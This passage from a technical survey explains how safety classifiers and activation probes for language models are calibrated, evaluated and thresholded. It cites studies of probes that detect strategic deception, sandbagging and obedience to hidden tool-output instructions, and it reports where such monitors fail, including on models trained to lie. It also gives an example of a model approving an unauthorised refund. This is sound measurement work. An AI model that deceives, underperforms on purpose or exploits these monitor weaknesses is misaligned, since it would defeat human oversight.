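One guard can also rank prompts better while another is better calibrated. Lek and colleagues built LLaDA-Guard, which estimates a text's log-likelihood under the unsafe and safe classes and uses the difference as its score. Its average ECE was 8.75%, against 13.84% for Qwen3Guard. The largest Qwen3Guard ranked prompts from the ToxicChat dataset better, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 89.8 against 84.5. But at the standard threshold of 0.5, LLaDA-Guard had the higher F1, at 77.6 against 68.9 for Qwen3Guard. A different threshold might have closed that gap. LLaDA-Guard's score is converted to a probability assuming that both classes are equally common, so it too would need the base-rate correction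 in real traffic.

### A calibrated probe

In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) measured a probe's calibration directly, though their labels were for correctness, not safety. They trained a linear probe on the last-layer activations of Gemma-2-2B at the final token to predict whether the model had answered a question correctly, so a higher score means a better answer. On 10,705 test answers, of which 81% were correct, the probe's AUROC was 0.88 but its ECE was 0.22. Its probabilities were too low, partly because the researchers had used class weights that reduced the influence of correct answers. Platt scaling cut the ECE to 0.006 and the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.09, and did not change the AUROC.

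They also asked the model to state its own confidence. Before any correction, these stated scores had an ECE of 0.07, a third of the probe's, but their AUROC was only 0.57 and they took only eight distinct values. With thresholds chosen so that 95% of accepted answers were correct, the probe could accept 62% of all answers and the stated scores none. The stated scores were therefore less useful for deciding which answers to accept, despite their lower ECE.

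The probe's probabilities were less reliable on six other question sets, where the model answered only 65% of the questions correctly. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the share of accepted answers that were correct fell from 95% to 88%. If the probe had accepted correct and incorrect answers at the same rates as before, the change in base rate alone would have lowered this share to about 89%. But the probe also accepted fewer of the correct answers, 63% instead of 76%, so its scores had shifted, and a base-rate correction cannot fix that. Updating the monitored model can shift a probe's scores in the same way, and the developer then has to refit $A$ and $B$ on new labelled examples.

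## Turning decision scores into divergence measures

A decision score describes a single output, whereas a *divergence* measures how far apart the distributions of two collections of outputs are. A developer needs a divergence to find out whether retraining made a model's representations of harmful and harmless prompts easier to tell apart. An ideal classifier's score compares the two distributions at a single point, and averaging such comparisons gives a divergence.

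### Density ratios

Let $u(x)$ be the density of unsafe cases at the vector $x$, meaning how tightly they cluster there, and $s(x)$ the density of safe cases. If a case at $x$ is unsafe with probability $p$ and the base rate is $\pi$, the odds form of Bayes' rule from the previous section becomes, in logarithms,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{u(x)}{s(x)} + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

If the classes are equally common, the last term is zero, and the log-odds of a classifier with exactly correct probabilities equal the *log density ratio*, $\log u(x)/s(x)$.

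Suppose each text has a single number $x$, which follows a normal distribution with variance 1 in both classes. The mean is 0 for safe texts and 2 for unsafe ones. Then

$$\log\frac{u(x)}{s(x)} = \frac{x^2}{2} - \frac{(x-2)^2}{2} = 2x - 2$$

At $x = 2$ the log ratio is 2, so unsafe texts are $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as dense there as safe ones. At $x = 1$ the densities are equal.

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* is the average of this log ratio over unsafe cases. The mean score of unsafe cases is 2, so the divergence is $2 \times 2 - 2 = 2$ nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Three other common measures are symmetric in the two classes. In the table, $m = (u+s)/2$ is an equal mixture of $u$ and $s$.

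| Measure | Definition | Range | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler, $\text{KL}(u \Vert s)$ | $\int u \log\frac{u}{s}\,dx$ | 0 to infinity | 2 |
| Jensen–Shannon, JS | $\tfrac12 \text{KL}(u \Vert m) + \tfrac12 \text{KL}(s \Vert m)$ | 0 to $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ | 0.337 |
| Total variation, TV | $\tfrac12 \int \lvert u - s\rvert\,dx$ | 0 to 1 | 0.683 |
| Bhattacharyya distance, $D_B$ | $-\log \int \sqrt{u\,s}\,dx$ | 0 to infinity | 0.5 |

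Total variation is the largest gap between recall and false-positive rate that any detector can achieve. In the example, the best rule flags every text with $x$ above 1. It has a recall of 84.1% and a false-positive rate of 15.9%, a gap of 0.683. Any detector's measured gap is therefore an estimated lower bound on total variation. Xu's detector has 93% recall and a 12% false-positive rate, which gives a lower bound of roughly 0.81 on the total variation between complying and refusing responses.

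### What the lowest possible loss measures

A classifier's training loss also estimates a divergence. With equal classes, the ideal probability is $p = u/(u+s) = u/(2m)$. Substituting it into the average log loss gives

$$-\tfrac12 \int u \log\frac{u}{2m}\,dx - \tfrac12 \int s \log\frac{s}{2m}\,dx = \log 2 - \text{JS}$$

In the example this is $0.693 - 0.337 = 0.356$, and no classifier can have a lower average log loss on new cases.

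The hinge loss, which support vector machines minimise, leads to a different measure. As the previous section showed, the best score is 1 wherever most cases are unsafe, and by symmetry it is −1 wherever most are safe. If a share $p$ of the cases at a point is unsafe, this leaves an average loss of $2\min(p, 1-p)$ there. Averaged over all cases, this is

$$\int \min(u, s)\,dx = 1 - \text{TV}$$

Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (2009) proved in *On surrogate loss functions and f-divergences* that every loss that depends only on the label times the score corresponds to exactly one divergence. The table gives four of their results for equal classes.

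| Loss | Ideal score | Lowest average loss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong verdicts | Sign of the log ratio | $\tfrac12(1 - \text{TV})$ | 0.159 |
| Hinge | Sign of the log ratio | $1 - \text{TV}$ | 0.317 |
| Logistic | Log ratio | $\log 2 - \text{JS}$ | 0.356 |
| Exponential, $e^{-yf}$ | Half the log ratio | $e^{-D_B}$ | 0.607 |

No such loss yields the Kullback–Leibler divergence, because swapping the classes changes its value. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, also worked in the other direction, deriving support vector machines from divergences.

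With the ideal hinge score, a text at $x = 1.1$, where the density ratio is 1.2, would get the same score of 1 as a text at $x = 4$, where the ratio is about 400. A real linear machine's scores do rise with $x$, but too slowly. Trained on unlimited data from the two distributions, with almost no penalty on the length of $w$, it would settle on the score $1.43(x - 1)$, while the true log ratio is $2(x - 1)$. Averaging its scores over unsafe texts would therefore give 1.43 instead of the correct 2 nats. Platt scaling on equally sized classes would restore the right slope here, because the score and the log ratio are both linear in $x$. In many dimensions, Platt scaling can only recover the density ratio of the scores, which carry less information than the vectors.

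### Errors in the estimate

These formulas assume the best possible classifier, so a classifier that is too simple underestimates the divergence. The linear machine above has an average hinge loss of 0.381, which gives an estimated total variation of 0.619 instead of the true 0.683. The error can be much larger if the true boundary is curved. In the earlier kernel example, with safe cases at 0 and 4 and unsafe ones at 2, the total variation is 1, but the best single cut gives an estimate of 0.5.

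Overfitting makes the divergence estimate too large. A classifier that perfectly separates randomly assigned labels has a training hinge loss of zero, so the estimated total variation is 1, although the true value is 0. On held-out examples, apart from sampling error, a poor classifier can only make the estimate too small.

Averaging log-odds gives no such protection. An overconfident classifier that outputs $4x - 4$ instead of $2x - 2$ would report a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 4 nats. A safer formula, the Donsker–Varadhan bound, holds for any score $T$:

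$$\text{KL}(u \Vert s) \ge \mathbb{E}_u[T] - \log \mathbb{E}_s[e^{T}]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_u$ and $\mathbb{E}_s$ are averages over unsafe and safe cases. The correct score gives exactly 2, a score with half the slope gives 1.5, and the overconfident score gives 0. The bound can be hard to estimate because the last term depends heavily on rare safe cases with high scores. For the correct score, half of $\mathbb{E}_s[e^T]$ comes from the 2.3% of safe cases with $x$ above 2.

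### Large divergences and single outputs

An operator cannot tell from a divergence, even an exact one, whether a particular output is unsafe, because a divergence is an average over many outputs. In the example, a text at $x = 1$ is equally likely under both distributions. A text at $x = 2$, the average for unsafe texts, has a density ratio of 7.4, but if one text in 1,000 is unsafe, the probability that this one is unsafe is only 0.7%. A divergence of 2 nats also does not guarantee a useful detector, since a threshold that flags 1% of safe texts would catch only 37% of unsafe ones.

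A few unusual cases can also account for most of a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose 10% of unsafe texts contain a phrase that appears in one safe text in 12.5 billion, and the other 90% have the same distribution as safe texts without the phrase. The divergence is again 2 nats, but the total variation distance is only 0.1. With equal classes, the best possible detector is wrong 45% of the time, compared with 15.9% in the original example.

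A small divergence is more informative than a large one. By *Pinsker's inequality*, $\text{TV} \le \sqrt{\text{KL}/2}$, so at 0.02 nats the total variation is at most 0.1 and no detector can have an error rate below 45%. At 2 nats the bound is 1, which total variation never exceeds anyway.

Like a classifier, all of these measures also pick up differences between the two sets of examples that have nothing to do with safety.

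### Measuring the gap between safe and harmful prompts

*LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (Haldar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses divergences to study safety training. Alignment methods train a model to make preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. The training loss uses the change in a response's log-probability as a score, much like a classifier's score. For the BCO method, the lowest possible loss is $\log 4 - 2\,\text{JS}$, with JS measured between preferred and rejected responses. This is twice the logistic result above, because BCO adds the losses of the two classes instead of averaging them. For KTO, the lowest loss is $1 - \text{TV}$. Haldar and colleagues designed a third method, KLDO, to estimate the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but found no closed-form match for the widely used method DPO. A follow-up, *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar,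 Mei and colleagues, 2026), extends the approach to training on numerical rewards, with above-average and below-average responses as the two classes.

The 2025 study also tested whether such training separates *prompts* inside the model. The researchers used 628 harmful prompts and 628 ordinary instructions, and trained each of five small open models with all four methods. They took last-layer activations, fitted a normal distribution to each group of prompts, and computed the Bhattacharyya distance. With means $\mu_u, \mu_s$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_u, \Sigma_s$, and with $\Sigma$ the average of the two matrices,

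$$D_B = \tfrac18 (\mu_u - \mu_s)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mu_u - \mu_s) + \tfrac12 \log\frac{\lvert\Sigma\rvert}{\sqrt{\lvert\Sigma_u\rvert\,\lvert\Sigma_s\rvert}}$$

In the worked example, the squared difference of means is 4 and the variances are equal, so the formula gives $4/8 = 0.5$. The table lists the distance after each kind of training, followed by the share of harmful requests from the AdvBench collection that got an undesired response.

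| Model | Untrained distance | DPO | KTO | BCO | KLDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 2.10 | 2.91 / 6.15% | 3.71 / 13.27% | 6.50 / 4.66% | 5.75 / 10.77% |
| Llama2-7B | 2.01 | 3.67 / 21.15% | 4.06 / 3.27% | 3.43 / 0.00% | 4.42 / 8.08% |
| Gemma2-2B | 1.14 | 1.20 / 5.00% | 1.76 / 4.23% | 2.91 / 1.73% | 10.13 / 2.88% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.10 | 2.02 / 87.69% | 5.01 / 40.38% | 8.94 / 3.08% | 5.98 / 1.92% |
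| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.17 | 4.10 / 4.62% | 4.25 / 0.96% | 11.77 / 0.58% | 9.19 / 0.19% |

Training increased the distance in 19 of the 20 cases. Models with greater distances tended to resist attacks better. The correlation between the distance and the logarithm of the attack success rate was −0.44 (p = 0.027), which accounts for about a fifth of the variation. Many of the models share a starting point, so they are not independent observations, and the correlation does not correct for this. Among the four versions of Llama2-7B, the one with the *smallest* distance was the only one that no attack broke.

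A comparison within one model gives somewhat better evidence. The researchers trained Llama3.2-1B on two datasets. In the first, the rejected answer to a safe prompt was a worse answer, and in the second it was a refusal. With all four methods, the second dataset increased the distance by 15% to 133% and reduced attack success by 30% to 59% compared with the first. But the size of one change did not reliably predict the size of the other, since KTO had the largest reduction in attack success although its distance rose by only 27%.

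The distances depend on the assumption that each cluster is normally distributed, which Haldar and colleagues justified by how two-dimensional plots looked. The distances presumably come from a reduced version of the activations, because with 628 prompts per class, the covariance matrix of activations with more than a thousand coordinates has a determinant of zero. The formula printed in the paper leaves out the square root. If the code has the same mistake, the distance between two identical clusters is not zero and varies with the scale of the activations, which would make comparisons between models unreliable.

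The figures suggest that the prompts were easy to separate from the start. With classes of equal size, the lowest possible error rate is at most $\tfrac12 e^{-D_B}$, which is 6% for a distance of 2.10. But the safe prompts were ordinary instructions, not hard negatives, so the distances do not show how well a model separates harder cases.

### Comparing the errors of two predictive models

A detector can also estimate a density ratio by modelling each class separately and checking which model fits a new text better. *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics* (Akrout, Kotevska and Wilson, 2026) did this with models that predict how a text's token vectors change from one token to the next.

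An embedding model first turns the tokens of a response into vectors $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_L$. The method appends nonlinear functions of each vector's coordinates to make a longer vector $z_k$. It then uses least squares to find a matrix $A_s$ that best predicts each vector from the one before it in safe responses, and a second matrix $A_u$ for unsafe responses. For a new response, each matrix makes its own predictions, and the method adds up the squared errors. With $P$ the operation that drops the appended coordinates,

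$$E_s = \sqrt{\sum_k \lVert y_{k+1} - P A_s z_k \rVert^2}, \qquad E_u = \sqrt{\sum_k \lVert y_{k+1} - P A_u z_k \rVert^2}$$

The decision score is $E_s - E_u$, which is high when the unsafe model predicts the text better. (The paper subtracts in the opposite order and flags low values.) A second pair of matrices does the same for prompts, and their squared errors go into the same sums.

To see why order can matter, suppose each token has one number. Each number is about 0.8 times the previous one in safe texts and about −0.8 times the previous one in unsafe texts, with the same random noise. Over a long text, both kinds have the same overall spread, so a histogram cannot distinguish them. For the sequence 1, 0.9, 0.7, the safe model predicts 0.8 and 0.72 for the last two numbers, while the unsafe model predicts −0.8 and −0.72. The total errors are 0.10 and 2.22, and the score of −2.11 clearly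 indicates a safe text.

If the errors of both models are normal with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the log density ratio of the sequence is $(E_s^2 - E_u^2)/(2\sigma^2)$. The detector's score has the same sign as this log ratio but can rank texts differently. For example, errors of 2 and 1 give a higher score than errors of 10 and 9.5, although the second pair has the larger difference of squares. The score, like a support vector machine's margin, is therefore not a density ratio.

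Akrout and Wilson (2026) show theoretically, in *Guarantees on Dynamical System Distinguishability for LLM Token Generation*, that a classifier using only the overall distribution of token vectors cannot have an error rate below $\tfrac12(1 - \text{TV})$, where TV is the total variation distance between the two classes' distributions. This distance can be tiny even when the dynamics differ greatly. If the sequences follow stable linear rules with independent normal noise, the error of the prediction-based method falls exponentially with the length of the text. On a dataset of made-up facts, the noise looked roughly normal and the separation grew with the square root of length, as predicted. The detectors did not transfer well between embedding models. Accuracy was 63.0% for a detector fitted on Qwen3 embeddings and tested on another model's, and 50.5% in the other direction.

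The safety results do not show the promised improvement with length. On 12,000 examples from the Aegis dataset, accuracy with Llama-3 embeddings was 80.3% on responses of any length and 80.2% on those of at least 150 tokens. On BeaverTails, F1 rose from 80.0% to 86.7% with Qwen3 embeddings. But the reported F1, recall and accuracy together determine the base rate and the false-positive rate, which give a different picture:

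| BeaverTails | All lengths | 150 tokens or more |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 80.0% | 86.7% |
| Recall | 78.3% | 89.5% |
| Accuracy | 78.4% | 81.4% |
| Base rate (calculated) | 55% | 68% |
| False-positive rate (calculated) | 21% | 36% |

Longer examples were more often unsafe, and the detector flagged more of both the safe and the unsafe ones. The gap between recall and false-positive rate fell from 57 points to 54, so the classes did not become easier to separate.

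Akrout and colleagues added the prompt to catch responses that are unsafe only in context. In their example, a customer asks about a missing package and the model approves a $250 refund without authority. Including prompts changed F1 by between −1.0 and +1.7 points across three datasets and three embedding models, counting responses of all lengths. The effect may be small partly because the score only adds prompt errors to response errors. If the safe models fit both the prompt and the response better, they also fit the pair better, so the method can catch the refund only if the response vectors already reflect the prompt.

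Akrout and colleagues also compare their method with guard models fine-tuned on the same datasets. The method's highest F1 scores, 77.0% on Aegis and 86.7% on BeaverTails, are for the longer responses only. The guard model fine-tuned on BeaverTails reached 87.3%, and the paper reports both 80.8% and 86.8% for the one fine-tuned on Aegis. The dynamical method takes less computation to fit, but a false-positive rate of 21% or more would make it unusable as the only filter on ordinary traffic.

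## Choosing a threshold: precision, recall and the cost of errors

An operator must pick a threshold before a classifier's decision score can lead to an action. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more unsafe outputs. The tradeoff depends on how much the scores of safe and unsafe outputs overlap.

In the previous section's example, scores follow a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on 0 for safe texts and 2 for unsafe ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. Suppose a service produces 100,000 responses a day, of which 100 are unsafe.

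| Threshold | False-positive rate | Recall | Unsafe flagged | Safe flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 15.9% | 84% | 84 | 15,850 | 0.5% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 64% | 64 | 4,995 | 1.3% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 37% | 37 | 999 | 3.6% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 14% | 14 | 100 | 12% |

Going from the first row to the last removes more than 99% of the false alarms but also five-sixths of the hits. Even in the last row, most flags are false alarms.

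### What precision depends on

Let $\pi$ be the base rate, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false-positive rate. Of $N$ cases, $\pi N$ are unsafe and the detector flags $R\pi N$ of them. It also flags $F(1-\pi)N$ of the safe ones. Precision $P$ is the unsafe share of all flags:

$$P = \frac{R\pi}{R\pi + F(1-\pi)}, \qquad \frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{R}{F} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The best probe that McKenzie and colleagues trained to recognise high-stakes conversations had 43% recall at a 1% false-positive rate. If a detector of unsafe responses did equally well on the 100,000 responses above, it would flag 43 of the 100 unsafe ones and 999 of the 99,900 safe ones. Its precision would be 4.1% (43 of 1,042 flagged responses). The table repeats the calculation at other base rates.

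| Base rate | Unsafe responses | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 21,500 | 500 | 97.7% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 4,300 | 900 | 82.7% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 430 | 990 | 30.3% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 43 | 999 | 4.1% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 4 | 1,000 | 0.4% |

Many test sets are half unsafe, as in the first row, so a precision measured on them says little about real traffic.

The odds formula also shows that cutting the false-positive rate can raise precision more than increasing recall does. At a base rate of 0.1%, doubling recall to 86% would raise precision only to 7.9%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 30%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes the same calculation for fraud defences. At the same base rate, a defence that stops 90% of attacks has a precision of 8.3% if it interferes with 1% of harmless interactions, and 47.4%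 if it interferes with 0.1%. Because operators rarely know the base rate, the paper recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates. It also suggests checking only high-value decisions, such as large money transfers, where attacks make up a larger share of cases.

### ROC and precision–recall curves

A *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve* plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes, and AUROC is the area under this curve. A *precision–recall curve* plots precision against recall. For a given test set, each point on one curve corresponds to a point on the other.

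If safe cases become ten times as common, the ROC curve doesn't change but the precision–recall curve drops. Random guessing gives an area of 0.5 under the ROC curve and an area equal to the base rate under the precision–recall curve, as *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) explains in a study of probes for faulty tool calls. An area of 0.3 under the precision–recall curve is therefore worse than guessing on a balanced test set, but 300 times the area that guessing gives at a base rate of 0.1%.

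AUROC has a different weakness, which is that it gives little weight to low false-positive rates. Rates between 0 and 1% cover a hundredth of the horizontal axis, so they contribute at most 0.01 to the area, even though an operator may use only those rates. Suppose detector A scores every unsafe case above 98% of the safe cases but below the other 2%. Its AUROC is 0.98, but it catches no unsafe cases at a 1% false-positive rate. Detector B scores 70% of the unsafe cases above all the safe ones and ranks the other 30% at random among the safe cases. Its AUROC is 0.85, but it can catch 70% of unsafe cases with no false positives. At a base rate of 0.1%, the area under the precision–recall curve is about 0.02 for A and 0.70 for B.

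The areas under the ROC and precision–recall curves can disagree here because the ROC curves of detectors A and B cross. *Resolving power* (2023) summarises a result by Davis and Goadrich that if one ROC curve were higher everywhere, both areas would favour the same detector. When the curves cross, the precision–recall area favours the detector that does better at low false-positive rates. But with few unsafe examples, the measured precision–recall curve is an imprecise estimate of the true one.

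In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute many researchers' view that the area under the precision–recall curve is generally better than the area under the ROC curve for rare classes. They show that the precision–recall area can unduly favour improvements for subgroups in which positive cases are more common, which may widen disparities between groups. *Benchmark of Data Preprocessing Methods for Imbalanced Classification* (2023) uses the area under only the part of the ROC curve where false-positive rates are low enough to be useful. An operator who already knows the acceptable false-positive rate can simply compare classifiers' recall at that rate.

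### High AUROC, low recall

McKenzie and colleagues tested their probes on six collections of text: 2,984 conversations with harmful requests, 1,513 prompts written to elicit harmful behaviour, 734 interactions involving software tools, 604 medical reports, 540 posts about mental health and 86 dialogues between doctors and patients. Half of each collection was high-stakes. They had trained the probes only on GPT-4o's conversations, so all six collections were new to the probes.

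Averaged over the collections, the attention probe had an AUROC of 0.916. When prompted to act as a classifier, the monitored model, Llama-3.3-70B, had 0.929 according to one passage of the paper and 0.970 according to a table. At a 1% false-positive rate the best probe had 43% recall, against 55% for the best language-model baseline. The probe needed roughly a millionth of the computation. Its recall at this rate was low on every collection except the medical reports. (The doctor–patient set has only 43 low-stakes dialogues, so a single false alarm there is already a rate of 2.3%.)

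McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the baselines could be used alone where false alarms directly affect users. But a "high-stakes" conversation is not necessarily unsafe, and such conversations may be much more common than one in 1,000. In a service that gives medical advice, where perhaps a tenth of conversations are high-stakes, the same probe would have a precision of 83%.

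Other detectors show the same gap between ranking and recall. The table below includes the *AgentDecept* probe for falsified reports and a combined detector that also covers concealment and equivocation. Their false-positive rates are per turn.

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) audited monitors with thresholds fixed before the test. Two combined activations with information visible in the text. One of these classified high-stakes inputs from McKenzie and colleagues' data, and the other predicted refusals. A third monitor used only activations to predict whether an agent built on the model Qwen2.5-7B would obey a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output.

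| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 1% | At 2% | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentDecept*, falsified reports | 0.979 | 19% | 57% | 100% | – |
| *AgentDecept*, all deception | 0.943 | 18% | 36% | 74% | – |
| Gao, high-stakes inputs | 0.957 | – | – | 64% | 74% |
| Gao, refusals | 0.935 | – | – | 72% | 78% |
| Gao, hidden instructions | 0.922 | – | – | 0% | – |

The percentages at the top are the false-positive rates that each threshold was meant to give. The last detector caught none of 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instruction at least once. Part of the reason is that Gao computed its AUROC over single attempts, but the 5% limit applied to cases with ten attempts each. One false alarm in any safe attempt counted against the limit. If each of ten independent attempts has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40%, so a 5% limit per case requires a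 much higher threshold than a 5% limit per attempt. An operator has to decide early whether the limit applies to a message, a conversation or a whole task.

*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports recall at a 1% false-positive rate as well as AUROC, because recall at a low false-positive rate can matter more than AUROC when monitoring is costly.

### F1 on rare cases

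F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, can also be written in terms of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + \text{FP} + \text{FN}}$$

Like precision, F1 depends on the base rate. A detector with 43% recall at a 1% false-positive rate has an F1 of 0.60 on a balanced test set and 0.08 at a base rate of 0.1%. Flagging every case in the balanced set would give an F1 of 0.67, so by this measure the detector is worse than blocking every output.

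Choosing the threshold with the highest F1 also fixes the relative weight of the two errors without regard to how much harm a missed case does. The denominator above equals the number of flagged cases plus the number of unsafe ones. Flagging one more case, with a probability $p$ of being unsafe, adds $2p$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises only if $p$ is greater than half the current F1. A weak detector whose F1 peaks at 0.1 would therefore flag any case with a probability above 5%, while a strong one that peaks at 0.9 would flag only those above 45%.

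With the normally distributed scores from the start of this section, F1 on a balanced test set peaks at a threshold of 0.84, where the detector flags 20% of safe texts. In traffic with one unsafe response in 1,000, this threshold produces about 20,000 false alarms a day and catches 88 of the 100 unsafe responses. F1 computed at that base rate peaks at a threshold of 3.1, where the detector catches only 14 of the 100.

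### Minimising expected cost

An operator can avoid this arbitrariness by stating the costs directly. Let a false alarm cost $c_F$ and a missed unsafe case $c_M$, and let correct decisions cost nothing. If a case is unsafe with probability $p$, flagging it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_F$ and letting it pass has an expected cost of $p\,c_M$. Flagging is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_M}$$

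If both errors are equally bad, this threshold is 0.5, a common default in classification software. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.01. The table shows the results of applying several rules to the same 100,000 responses, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 99. "Uncorrected" probabilities are calculated as if both classes were equally common, and "corrected" ones use the true base rate of 0.1%.

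| Rule | Score threshold | Hits | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | – | 0 | 0 | 9,900 |
| Uncorrected probability above 0.5 | 1.00 | 84 | 15,850 | 17,400 |
| Corrected probability above 0.5 | 4.45 | 1 | 0 | 9,800 |
| Corrected probability above 0.01 | 2.16 | 44 | 1,552 | 7,100 |

The default threshold of 0.5 fails whether or not the probabilities are corrected. It causes so many false alarms with uncorrected probabilities that the operator would be better off without a detector, and it flags almost nothing with corrected ones. The cost-based threshold reduces the total cost of errors by 28%. Only 2.7% of its flags are correct. This is higher than the 1% threshold because 1% is the minimum probability for flagging a case, and most flagged cases exceed it.

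The rule can also use the density ratio from the previous section. With $u(x)$ and $s(x)$ the densities of unsafe and safe cases, it flags a case when

$$\frac{u(x)}{s(x)} > \frac{c_F}{c_M} \times \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

Here the right-hand side is $999/99$, or about 10, which is also the slope of the ROC curve at the chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold slightly would raise recall by about ten times as much as it raises the false-positive rate. Below that threshold, the gain in recall is smaller and no longer justifies the extra false positives.

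This method requires the probabilities to be accurate near the threshold. A probability of 1% is hard to check, because a thousand labelled cases at that level would contain only about ten unsafe ones. A wrong base rate also shifts the threshold. If one response in 10,000 is unsafe instead of one in 1,000, the best score threshold rises from 2.16 to 3.31. The rule also gives each type of error a fixed cost, although an answer about explosives may do far more harm than an insult. An operator with separate detectors for different harms can set different costs for each.

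Gao writes a similar objective as $bR - cF$ minus the cost of running the monitor. Since $R$ and $F$ are rates within each class, the benefit $b$ and the cost $c$ must reflect how common each class is. Gao did not measure these costs and used a limit on false alarms instead.

### Maximising recall under a false-positive limit

Many operators cannot put a number on a missed attack but do know how many false alarms they can tolerate. They can choose the threshold $t$ that solves

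$$\max_t\ R(t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(t) \le \alpha$$

Raising the threshold never increases recall, so the solution is the lowest threshold that keeps the false positive rate within the limit $\alpha$. To find it, the operator scores a set of safe cases that were not in the classifier's training data. With 1,000 such cases and a limit of 1%, the threshold is the eleventh-highest score, so that ten cases score above it.

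An operator can apply this rule without error costs, calibrated probabilities or unsafe examples, but needs unsafe examples to measure its recall. The rule assumes that the safe cases resemble safe traffic and that there are enough of them to measure a small rate, which the next section discusses.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research used such a rule in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), they trained several kinds of probe on Llama-3.3-70B, and logistic regression best distinguished deceptive responses from text unrelated to deception. They trained on statements of fact that followed a prompt to pretend to be honest or deceptive, leaving out the end of each statement so that the probe could not simply learn whether the statement was true. A new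 response's score is the average over its tokens. The researchers set the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on responses to Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and reported a recall of at least 96%.

Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that figure only by copying a discrepancy in the released code. The method was to average the token scores within each Alpaca response and take the 99th percentile of those averages, but the code took the 99th percentile of all the individual token scores. After Cooney and colleagues corrected this, recall on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

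The two thresholds can differ. Suppose that of 100 harmless responses, 98 have 200 tokens each, all scoring 0, and two have 5 tokens each, all scoring 3. The ten high-scoring tokens are only 0.05% of the total, so the 99th percentile of token scores is 0. A detector that flags every response with an average score above 0 then flags 2% of the responses, twice the limit. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warned that small changes, such as using a different layer, could greatly alter recall at the chosen threshold.

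Performance also varied widely between tests. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes of the same design on the smaller model Gemma-2-9B and tested them on ten datasets, with an average AUROC of 0.689. The AUROC was 0.984 on a game in which the model had to convince someone of a falsehood, 0.518 on deliberate underperformance and 0.374 on questions that pressured the model to lie about facts it could otherwise state correctly. The last figure is below 0.5, which means that honest responses tended to score higher than lies, so no threshold would have made that detector useful.

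A threshold can fail on new models even when the classifier still ranks their responses well above chance. When Cooney and colleagues tested the Apollo design on models trained to lie, the median AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75, while the median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, which means that recall was only about four percentage points higher than the false-positive rate. If scores in both classes were normal with equal variance, the best threshold would give a gap of about 37 points at an AUROC of 0.75. Alpaca responses were probably a poor guide to how these models score when they answer questions about themselves.

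Hollinsworth and colleagues also found that results depended on the monitored model. They set each probe's threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores of 2,500 honest responses, which should give a false-positive rate of 5%. They then gave models questions with an answer key and asked the models whether they would have answered the same way without it. On Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, and on Nemotron-3 Super, Nemotron-3 Ultra and Kimi K3, one type of probe flagged 53% to 97% of lies, with a false-positive rate of 0% to 7%. On Qwen3.5-2B and Nemotron-3 Nano, this probe and a related one had false-positive rates of 20% to 97%.

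### Minimising a weighted error over several datasets

A single false-positive rate cannot distinguish a false alarm on a recipe from one on a question about computer security. Kramár and colleagues therefore gave separate weights to different kinds of error when they set thresholds for their Gemini probes. With $E_i$ the error rate on dataset $i$, their threshold is

$$\tau^* = \arg\min_\tau \frac{\sum_i w_i E_i(\tau)}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} 50 & \text{false alarms on ordinary traffic} \\ 5 & \text{missed attacks} \\ 2 & \text{false alarms on hard negatives} \end{cases}$$

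Kramár and colleagues explain that attacks are rare and that the system should almost never flag ordinary prompts, while an occasional false alarm on a security question is acceptable. Because the validation data contained no hard negatives, the weight of 2 on false positives for such prompts affected only the overall error on the test data, not the threshold. They therefore chose the threshold that minimised the share of short attacks missed plus ten times the false-positive rate on short ordinary prompts.

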